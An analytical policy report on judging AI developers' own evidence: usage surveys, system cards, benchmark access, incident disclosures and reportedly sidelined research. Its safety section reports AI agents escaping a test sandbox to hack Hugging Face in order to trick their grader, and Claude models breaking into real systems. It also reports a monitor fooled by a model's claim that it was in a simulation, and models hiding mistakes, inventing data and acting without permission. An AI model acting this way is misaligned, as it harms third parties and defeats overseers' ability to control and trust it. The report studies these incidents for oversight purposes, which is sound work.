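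Commits are also an imperfect measure, for the same reason as the pull requests in the Microsoft and Accenture experiments. Anthropic concedes that more code does not mean better code or better business results. It did check one aspect of quality by comparing agents' code with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed about as much of each within 90 days.

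Anthropic's workers had reasons to use Claude heavily whether or not it helped. One described "eternal pressure" to move fast and "use Claude for everything". Staff may also worry that criticizing their employer's product will hurt their careers, and those who own shares would gain if customers believed the product had transformed the staff's work. These incentives affect records of hiring and meetings less than they affect interviews, but pressure to use Claude can raise the usage figures.

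By August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. This ratio reveals little about output, since agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The findings about people are more useful to other employers. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. A company selling AI would not advertise that reading burden, although saying that "human attention is the bottleneck" also praises the agents' speed.

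### How the choice of respondents changes a headline

The Anthropic Economic Index Survey, whose first results appeared in June 2026, has a far larger sample. Anthropic invited a random selection of Claude users, left out those with fewer than five recent sessions, and matched the answers of about 9,700 people to their usage. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year.

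A headline saying that a third of workers expect AI to do most of their tasks would be wrong. Computer and mathematical occupations supplied about 30% of the respondents but employ 4% of American workers. How much this affects the result depends on how much the groups' answers differ. Suppose that 60% of the computer workers expected AI to do most of their tasks, compared with 25% of other Claude users and 10% of people who rarely use AI. These percentages are invented, but they reproduce the survey's overall result.

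| Group the figure describes | Share expecting AI to do most of their tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude users in the survey's mix of occupations (30% computer workers) | 35.5% |
| Claude users in the national mix (4% computer workers) | 26.4% |
| All workers in the national mix, if half rarely use AI | 18.2% |

Analysts can make the first correction by giving computer workers' answers less weight. They can't make the second from this survey because it includes nobody who rarely uses Claude, and collecting more responses from Claude users would not help. Women made up only 12% of respondents. To match the national workforce, analysts would have to count each woman's answer about six times as much as each man's, and those answers would still come only from women who often use Claude. Anthropic says the survey does not represent the general population.

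Other results are hard to interpret without a baseline. One respondent in ten thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year, which is slightly below the ordinary American rate of job loss. Only 38% of those respondents blamed AI, or about 4% of the whole sample. Respondents were more pessimistic about others, with more than a third putting the chance of a junior colleague losing a job above 60%.

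The people who handed the most work to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Delegating work may make people better off, which would be welcome news for Anthropic, or enthusiasts may delegate more. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't rule out the second explanation, though the pattern held when it allowed for how long people had used Claude. Most respondents (68%) also said they learn more with AI, but programmers who learned with an assistant in Anthropic's own randomised experiment did worse on the quiz. People can feel that they are learning when they are not, so an experiment deserves more weight than a survey when the two disagree about learning.

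### Asking a cross-section of firms

Independent researchers can avoid the problem of selected customers by sampling from a list of all firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) did this for *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, choosing firms to reflect each economy's mix of sizes and industries. About 70% of the firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported that it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years.

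Executives also have to guess what would have happened without AI, and they may be too far from the work to notice a small change. If ten people in a firm of 100 each save 50 minutes on a typical day, the firm saves about 1% of its total working time. If those ten spend the saved time on leisure, a survey of workers will show a large benefit and a survey of executives will show none. Both results would be accurate, but they answer different questions, and a treasury forecasting economic growth needs the executives' answer.

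The survey of executives is also compatible with what Anthropic heard from its customers. If one firm in ten uses AI as intensively as Claude's business customers do, and two-thirds of those firms are hiring less because of AI, compared with 5% of all other firms, then only about 11% of all firms are hiring less because of it. The timing differs too, since the executives were looking back from early 2026 or before, and the models have improved a great deal since. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the following three years, despite the lack of an effect so far.

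A state labour department could combine the strengths of both approaches by surveying a random sample of employers every year, including those that have never bought an AI tool, with questions based on Anthropic's interviews. It could ask how many people each employer had planned to hire, how many it hired, which posts it left empty after resignations and whether it cut back on contractors. The answers would show how common these changes are.

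## Safety tests and risk reports written by the developer

Outsiders need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Most of what the public learns about such tests comes from developers' own system cards. A typical system card gives the model's scores on tests of ability, including tests of whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It also reports how often the model deceived testers or exceeded its instructions, what safeguards the developer added and which faults remain.

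Some of these claims are that a model can do something, and others are that it cannot or will not. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. It also said the model was much harder to "jailbreak" (trick into breaking its safety rules) than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A legislator should treat these claims differently, because a single success can prove that a model has an ability, but tests can't prove that it lacks one, however often it fails them.

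### Showing an ability and ruling one out

In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not "rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After more testing, the company concluded on 1 September that it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A less cautious developer could have presented the inconclusive early results as a sign that the model was safe.

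A model's failure on a test is more reassuring if the test was likely to reveal the ability. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can break into a bank's network. If the model breaks into a realistic copy of such a network, the question is settled. If it fails a test that would reveal the ability 95% of the time, the legislator's estimate should fall to about 5%. If the test would reveal the ability only 60% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 29%.

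Testers can miss an ability because they write poor prompts or give the model too few attempts or too little time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Some could also do far more reasoning than OpenAI's products allow. A test that was shorter or allowed less reasoning might have shown nothing unusual.

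A developer needs a great many trials to support a claim that a model will not misbehave. A model that misbehaves in 2% of runs has about a one in 20 chance of getting through 150 runs without a fault. If people used it a million times a day, it would misbehave about 20,000 times a day. Even a much longer test is reassuring only if its tasks resemble the model's real work. Strauss and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour varies with its instructions and surroundings, and that safeguards in a developer's own app may be missing from another business's product built on the same model.

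A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Testers usually worry that it will behave better than it would in real use, but it could also behave worse if it treats its actions as having no consequences.

### Who sets the pass mark

The developer decides which results would count as dangerous, which tests to run and when to stop testing. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after its model Astra came close to the critical cyber threshold. Rules that predate such a capable model may well need revision, and OpenAI later placed Astra in the critical category. But a company that revises its rules while deciding how to release a product could weaken them to suit the product, so readers should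 compare the old and new versions.

Developers can also choose a flattering comparison. OpenAI states that Astra is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a regulator can't tell from this whether Astra is hard enough to jailbreak. If the success rate of jailbreak attempts fell from 10% on the old model to 1% on the new one, someone who made 100 independent attempts on the new model would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

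A developer can benefit from a high score on one test in a system card and a low score on another. A high score on a coding test helps sell the model, so the developer has good reason to find the prompts and settings that produce one. The developer has less reason to try hard on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, where a high score may delay the release. A regulator can check for this by asking whether testers gave the model the same tools, time and number of attempts in both tests.

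OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a more demanding document called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about how risky a system is. A system card can list many passed tests without showing that, together, they cover the ways the model could do harm. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI because the new complexity of more capable models makes it hard to be as rigorous.

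### FrontierMath and access to the questions

Success on a test is weaker evidence of ability if the developer could have seen the answers. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch commissioned the problems from dozens of mathematicians and kept nearly all of them private so that models could not learn the answers from the internet. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%.

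Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark only around the time of that announcement. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which several contributors had not known. Epoch said its contract had stopped it from revealing the partnership earlier, but admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open with contributors. It also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems.

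There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on the answers, for example by learning which kinds of problem its model needs to practise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which solved only about 10% of the problems, a lower score than OpenAI had announced. Customers therefore could not buy the performance OpenAI had announced. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the company had originally tested a different version, with more computing power, on a different selection of problems.

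Epoch has since published details of OpenAI's access and kept some solutions from the company. A model that had memorised the other solutions would do noticeably worse on the problems whose solutions were withheld, which makes memorisation simple to check for. Withholding solutions also makes very high scores more convincing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. If a fifth of the solutions were withheld, a model that had memorised all the others but could solve nothing new would score only 80%.

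### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues analysed about two million of these comparisons. They found that a few large developers could privately test many variants of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

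A score chosen from 27 private tests has the same weakness as a favourable study chosen from several unpublished ones. If all 27 variants were equally good, but luck typically moved each score up or down by 10 points, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the copies' scores differed by 17 points.

Private testing can help users if the variants differ in quality and the developer releases the best one. But Meta advertised the score of an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version people could download ranked 32nd when the leaderboard's organisers tested it.

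Singh and several colleagues worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. The organisers disputed parts of the study and said any developer could submit several variants. They tightened their rules after the Llama 4 episode and began to label some new scores as preliminary until enough people had voted. But they still allowed private tests, so readers need to know how many variants a developer tried and whether the highest-scoring variant is the one it released.

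### Break-ins that safety tests did not predict

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published safety results that appeared to harm them. OpenAI had little choice about admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Forlini, Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It had more choice about what to reveal later, and Platformer notes that nobody required it to publish as much detail as it did.

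Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. The review followed OpenAI's disclosure, McKerchar writes in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left it connected.

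*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's first review had missed the relevant records, and staff found them only while gathering files for an outside investigation by METR, the non-profit that ran the programming trials. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

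Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had pursued its task recklessly. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The July explanation had suited Anthropic better because it put most of the blame on the test environment, and anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the problem.

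In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that such serious misbehaviour was possible. None of them had included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting evidence about whether the targets were real.

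Anthropic has since recreated that situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are hard to interpret. The automated tester was set up to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised them. In every harmful run, the model had also concluded, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake, so the results may not show how it would act on real systems. But Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated during the original attack, when they were real.

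The same assessment also contains results that favour Anthropic. The newer models scored better, and the company found that the filters on one of its commercial models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic designed these tests itself, so the reassuring findings need independent checking more than its admissions do. Anthropic also published an unfavourable result about its safeguards. A monitoring system that reviews models' actions afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the attack, because the model said it believed it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

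### The model that OpenAI cancelled

In late September OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was more capable than its predecessors but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

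OpenAI's decision to cancel a model after safety tests is more convincing than a promise to be careful, because cancelling a product costs money. But the tests also found faults that would annoy customers. Even a business that doesn't care about AI safety needs an accurate record of what an AI agent did when managing its accounts. OpenAI also had another new model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released that month (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). The cancellation shows that OpenAI's tests could stop a release, but not that they would do so if the fault harmed only outsiders and the company had nothing else to offer.

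According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the decision after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. The company was willing to explain itself, since its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave the newspaper an interview. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have announced the cancellation without the story.

OpenAI's disclosure of six other incidents earlier that month had no such obvious trigger. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models had concealed mistakes, searched for other people's login credentials and uploaded files to public websites. One invented earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. The earliest incident happened the previous October, about 11 months before the announcement. OpenAI now promises to report straightforward cases within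 six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Its safety and alignment teams review the cases, and employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership.

| Disclosure in 2026 | What happened just before | What readers could not tell at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (21 July) | Hugging Face announced the breach | How many agents took part |
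| Claude entered three organisations' systems (30 July) | OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack | That there had been a fourth incident in January |
| Six more OpenAI incidents (16 September) | OpenAI and outside researchers published reports on the Hugging Face attack | How many other cases OpenAI had considered |
| OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | The Wall Street Journal reported the decision | How far the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standard |

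These admissions are strong evidence that the events happened, since a developer would gain little by inventing a break-in that the victim could deny. They are much weaker evidence that nothing worse happened. They also can't show which developer is safest, because the number of incidents a company reports depends on how hard it looks. If two developers each had ten incidents, and one found eight while the other found two, the more careful company would appear four times as dangerous. A legislature that punished companies based on the number of incidents they reported would encourage them to stop looking. Some laws now require developers to report certain serious incidents, but a company can only report the incidents it notices.

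### What outsiders found

Outside researchers changed the public account of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate, and they published a 91-page analysis alongside the company's own 37-page report. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the attack involved roughly 700 agents, not one or two as people had previously believed. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

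The METR and Redwood researchers also told Forlini that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their hacking test worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. Media accounts had often suggested that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but the researchers said the agents already knew how to produce them. The difference matters for designing safeguards, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in.

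OpenAI gave the researchers records from about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning, and let the researchers speak to staff. But it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the events leading to the breach had begun in May. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. Without it, readers can't judge how much the instructions encouraged the behaviour.

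The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides a more independent comparison. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, but we can't compare the models' rates without knowing how many tests each took.

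Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so a misconfiguration can't explain the model's behaviour in that test. This counts against Anthropic's first interpretation of its own incidents, which it had offered five days before the institute published its finding on 4 August.

Few outsiders have such access, so others score developers on how much they disclose. The best-known example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The 2025 edition rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they described their training data and risk tests. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had also changed which companies and indicators they included. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

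A high score on the index shows that a company answered many questions, not that its answers were correct or its models safe. A company could score well for fully describing a weak safety test. The index is more useful for finding gaps. If most developers explain how they tested for a particular risk and one does not, a regulator has good reason to ask that company about its testing.

### Whether warnings are a form of advertising

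Some critics think developers publicise dangerous behaviour because it makes their products look powerful. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta mocks Anthropic's disclosure as a boast that it had outdone OpenAI by breaking into three companies. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra gives this suspicion some support. The company had just added safeguards because of the model's hacking ability, but it also used the model's perfect ExploitBench score as a selling point.

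But marketing is a poor explanation for much of what the companies disclosed. A company that wanted only to advertise its agents' skill would have no reason to admit that it had failed to notice them attacking another firm for about a week. Hugging Face, METR and the UK institute also supplied evidence of their own. Both the warnings and the response were costly, too. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, and according to Constantin, its new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

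Newton (2026) sensibly argues in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* that AI companies are poor messengers about safety but that ignoring them would be foolish. A legislator can accept that a model broke into a company's systems without accepting the developer's preferred law or its forecast of what AI will do next. In its assessment, for instance, Anthropic moves from the incidents to its support for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. The incidents are relevant to that proposal, but they don't show that it would work or that Anthropic's version is the best one.

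Developers may also gain from describing a failure as a sign of powerful AI when ordinary carelessness contributed to it. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents, and McKerchar makes a similar argument about the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. OpenAI blames both weak security and models that improved faster than it expected. A legislature could require developers to isolate and monitor models during dangerous tests without first deciding how much the models contributed to the incidents.

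## Research that developers did not publish

When a developer doesn't release a study, policymakers usually hear about it only if an employee talks to a reporter, a researcher resigns or internal papers leak. These accounts can come from people who saw the work, but readers often can't tell who those people are or what they left out.

### Two reports about OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 the magazine WIRED, citing four unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the company, had left in September after telling colleagues in a farewell message that his team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had also left, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

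Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal memo that WIRED obtained. He did not want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects, but argued that a company releasing AI should build solutions as well as raise problems. OpenAI told WIRED that it had expanded the scope of its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. The complaint could still be true, because a team can study more subjects while publishing fewer unwelcome findings.

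*Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026), an essay The New York Times published on 30 April, cites several sources who described projects that could have produced unflattering results. The projects covered AI's environmental impact, gaps in ChatGPT use between men and women and between urban and rural users, ChatGPT's influence on career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Sun wrote that Chris Lehane, the veteran lobbyist who joined OpenAI in 2024, and his team "appeared to deprioritize" these projects. An unnamed employee recalled Lehane refusing to release anything "about a problem until we have a solution for it".

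Lehane told Sun that the economists on OpenAI's global affairs team should inform policy, not do "niche" academic research. "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," Lehane said. This is a reasonable objection to some of the projects. Saunders, whose newsletter post *AI Politics 13* is highly critical of OpenAI, concedes that long-run forecasts about such a new technology may be premature. The objection is weaker for research on environmental effects, because legislators already have to deal with them. Saunders notes that several states passed bills last year on who pays the costs of data centres, and that they relied on public records such as utility filings because the companies' own data were not available.

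Other writers have made the allegations sound more certain than the original reports did. Saunders refers to "killed" studies and thinks Sun's reporting suggests that OpenAI produced long-run forecasts and withheld them. Sun did not report that any of the five projects was finished, or how far each had got. eWeek describes accusations of "censoring", but Cunningham's message, as quoted, described a tension. There is fairly good evidence that executives' views about publicity and policy affected which economic research OpenAI pursued, but much weaker evidence that the company buried a completed study.

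### What happens if problems must wait for solutions

Kwon's memo and the unnamed employee's account agree that OpenAI's leaders wanted solutions to accompany problems. The memo is the stronger evidence because an executive wrote it in the company's defence. But Kwon described an expectation that OpenAI would help solve problems, whereas the employee described solutions as a condition for publishing.

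Such a condition could distort the published record even if every study eventually appeared. Suppose a team finishes one study favorable to the company and one unfavorable study each month. If the company publishes the favorable studies at once and holds the others for nine months while it looks for solutions, it will have published 12 favorable studies and three unfavorable ones by the end of the first year. Four-fifths of the published studies would be favorable, compared with half of those the team had finished.

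Developers might never publish their worst findings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe that when asbestos companies and Exxon discovered that their products were harmful, no remedy would have preserved their profits. A company that waits to publish until it has a solution it likes will therefore hold back longest the findings that most threaten its business.

Delaying publication is sometimes justified. A software company that finds a security flaw often fixes it before announcing it, because an early announcement would help attackers. But publishing an estimate of job losses doesn't help anyone cause them, and a government may need years to prepare a response. A developer could also report a problem and let others propose solutions.

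### Who approves an economist's paper

OpenAI's economists used to work in its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its staff to other teams when its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. The economists moved under Chatterji. By spring 2026, Sun was describing economists as part of the global affairs team, which handles OpenAI's relations with governments.

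A head of public affairs who oversees research is also responsible for the company's reputation and political influence. An unflattering paper that a research director would count as a success may make that job harder. The head of public affairs can stop a project without forbidding it, by refusing to assign staff or asking for another round of checks, and researchers who want to be promoted will learn which proposals to avoid. This arrangement has one advantage, since economists who work with policy staff may hear sooner what legislators need to know.

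Anthropic's economists belong to the Anthropic Institute, which the company set up in March 2026 and which co-founder Jack Clark leads. Sun found Anthropic's researchers "less afraid to highlight the bad alongside the good", and cites a paper on people who let Claude make consequential personal decisions and often regretted it. But Clark also speaks to the media for Anthropic and has a large financial stake in it, so its economists are not independent of the company's interests either. Saunders suggests that Anthropic publishes unfavorable results partly to build its brand. As with OpenAI, Anthropic's published papers can't show what the company has withheld.

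There appears to be no public account of who can block an economist's paper at Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that technology companies' researchers generally need approval to publish and are bound by extensive non-disclosure agreements. They also write that, in an older dispute, Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru for refusing to retract work on the problems of large language models. Google said that Gebru had resigned.

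OpenAI has published more detail about its terms for outsiders. In June, OpenAI (2026) invited economists to apply for its Economic Research Exchange, which offers a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant and access to approved usage data. Researchers design and analyse their studies independently, but they must share intermediate findings with the company and coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path", which is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

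Checking for privacy and legal problems is a normal condition of using customers' data, but "appropriate context" could mean anything from adding a footnote to rewriting the conclusion. The invitation sets no deadline for the review and doesn't specify what happens if the researcher and the company disagree. It describes its terms as preliminary, so the signed contracts may be clearer.

### What OpenAI has published since

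OpenAI has published a good deal of economic research since WIRED's report. Some of it is uncomfortable for the company, so OpenAI is not hiding every sign of disruption. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework*, released in April 2026, puts 18% of US jobs, or about 27 million, at relatively high risk of automation in the near term. Another 24% are likely to be reorganised, 12% could grow and 46% face less immediate change.

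OpenAI presented the research reassuringly. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), based on an early look at the study, emphasised that workers in the most vulnerable jobs might not automatically lose them. The company's global affairs newsletter then combined the job categories with a survey of 5,060 people. OpenAI's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026) reports that workers in high-risk jobs were no more worried about losing them than most others, though they wanted more control over how their employers used AI. This shows little about the risk, since these workers may not know how OpenAI rates their jobs.

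The study appeared in the same month as a white paper in which OpenAI proposed a 32-hour working week and a public fund that would give citizens a stake in AI companies. The timing is consistent with OpenAI holding back bad news until it had solutions to offer, but also with public concern about jobs having prompted both documents.

OpenAI has published on one of the topics it reportedly sidelined. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) covers a study released in September 2025, well before Sun's essay. OpenAI had estimated that up to 80% of ChatGPT's users were male in the first weeks after its launch. By June 2025, people with typically female names were using it slightly more than those with typically male names. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (May 2026) reported that users with typically feminine names made up a growing share.

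Both results were good news for OpenAI. They don't show whether women use ChatGPT as much as men at work, or whether OpenAI's economists had planned to study that. Only reporting a wide or growing gap would show that the company is willing to publish bad news on the subject. The May update also describes how use spread in more countries, but it doesn't address whether rural residents of any one country are falling behind.

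The Exchange invites proposals on how AI affects students' career choices and on who is not benefiting from AI. OpenAI may have reconsidered its priorities after the criticism, or it may never have objected to these subjects. Either way, a new study by outsiders won't show what happened to an earlier study by OpenAI staff.

Another developer's published research can sometimes fill a gap. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion US Technical Report* (2026) classifies American counties as metropolitan, micropolitan (containing smaller towns) or rural, the kind of breakdown that OpenAI reportedly sidelined. Microsoft's data can help a state find places where few people use AI, but they can't show how people in those places use ChatGPT.

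### When documents confirmed the suspicion

Documents have done much more to settle such disputes at other companies. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research on the company's platforms, including Instagram's harmful effects on some teenagers' mental health. The documents showed that the company, now called Meta, had studied the problem and kept findings to itself. They did not settle how much harm Instagram causes, because much of the research relied on teenagers' own reports of how it made them feel.

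Four Meta employees later gave Congress another set of documents and accused the company of hiding research on risks to children in its apps and virtual-reality products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that staff had worried since at least 2017 that children were lying about their age to use products designed for older people. The whistleblowers alleged that Meta had deleted or edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using the devices. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

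Both accounts of the deletions could be partly true, because deleting data to comply with a privacy rule can also remove inconvenient evidence. The alleged legal advice is more troubling for anyone who relies on leaks. If researchers never collect the data, there is no finding to leak, and the company can truthfully report that it has no evidence of harm.

Exxon's case took much longer to emerge. From the late 1970s, its scientists produced projections of carbon emissions and global warming that Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "remarkably accurate". Readers can now compare those projections with the temperatures that followed, without having to trust Exxon or its critics. Exxon's scientists published some of their climate research in journals. The old documents were damaging mainly because the company had publicly cast doubt on its own scientists' conclusions.

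These cases show that companies sometimes hide serious findings, but not how often accusations of hiding them are true. People remember Meta and Exxon because documents supported the critics, and they tend to forget accusations that were never confirmed. The OpenAI dispute also lacks comparable evidence, since the public has a farewell message, a memo and several people's recollections, but no unpublished study.

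### How much weight an unnamed source deserves

Reporters can check an unnamed source's job and ask others to confirm the story, but readers have to trust that they did. Sun writes in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* that the Times essay took two and a half months and more than 50 interviews. This is reassuring about the reporting in general, but readers can't tell much from it about how many people confirmed this particular claim, because most of those interviewed would have known nothing about OpenAI's unpublished research.

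Readers cannot tell from either article whether WIRED and Sun spoke to the same people, which affects how much the second report adds. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that a developer routinely holds back unwelcome findings. Suppose also that a report like WIRED's has a 50% chance of appearing if the developer does so, and a 10% chance if it merely has some disappointed researchers. One report would then raise the reader's estimate to about 63%. A second report with the same probabilities would raise it to about 89% if its sources were independent, but would add almost nothing if the same people had repeated the same story.

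Sources may also have incomplete information. An economist whose paper stalled may not know that lawyers had found a privacy problem, and one whose proposal lost its funding may blame censorship when a manager thought the research design was weak. People who leak documents also choose which ones to release. A leaked email rejecting an unflattering study would be weaker evidence of suppression if unreleased emails showed that the developer had also rejected ten flattering ones.

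Cunningham is more credible than the unnamed sources in some respects. The farewell message was addressed to colleagues, who could have recognised a false description of their own team, and leaving a job is a greater sacrifice than complaining about it. Cunningham had also co-authored published research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT. According to the staff profile *Tom Cunningham*, the economist now works for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's reputation depends on its independence from developers, but it also needs their cooperation to test unreleased models, so Cunningham now has reasons both to criticise OpenAI and to avoid doing so.

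The silence of other employees is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, in addition to the usual confidentiality agreements, and stopped after reporters revealed the practice in 2024. Bak-Coleman and colleagues infer from leaks at technology companies that much more suppressed research probably exists. They may well be right, but nobody can estimate the amount from leaks alone.

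These accounts give legislators reason to ask OpenAI about the five topics, and not to treat its published papers as a complete record of what its economists have studied. They do not justify penalising the company or assuming that the missing results were alarming, because even the people who began a study may not have known what it would find.

### Records that would settle the dispute

OpenAI could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing a dated list of its economic research projects, including those it stopped. The list would look different depending on whether Lehane's explanation or the critics' account is correct.

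| What to check | If OpenAI was favouring practical research | If it was avoiding bad publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Which projects it stopped | Academic projects of all kinds, including flattering ones | Mostly projects likely to embarrass it |
| Reasons managers gave at the time | Weak methods, cost or little use to policymakers | Effects on the company's image |
| Time from finished draft to publication | Similar for good and bad news | Longer for bad news |

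A public register of studies begun would let outsiders make these comparisons routinely, as drug trial registers do. Each entry would need the question, the data, the starting date and what became of the study. The company could keep commercially sensitive details confidential for a fixed period, provided that the entry appeared when the work began.

OpenAI already has a small part of such a register. Its page on research collaborators names the 19 people in the Exchange's first group, under 14 entries, but does not list their research questions. If the company added those questions now and later linked each one to a paper or an explanation of why there was none, readers could see which studies had not led to a paper. This would cover only outside researchers, while the dispute concerns OpenAI's own staff.

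A register would also miss studies that managers rejected before work began, and companies could call early work "exploration" to avoid listing it. A legislative committee could learn about some of this work by asking a developer in writing whether anyone had proposed research on a particular harm and, if so, who had turned it down and why. If the developer replied that nobody had studied the harm, the committee could pay for an independent study.

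## Disclosure, pre-registration and replication

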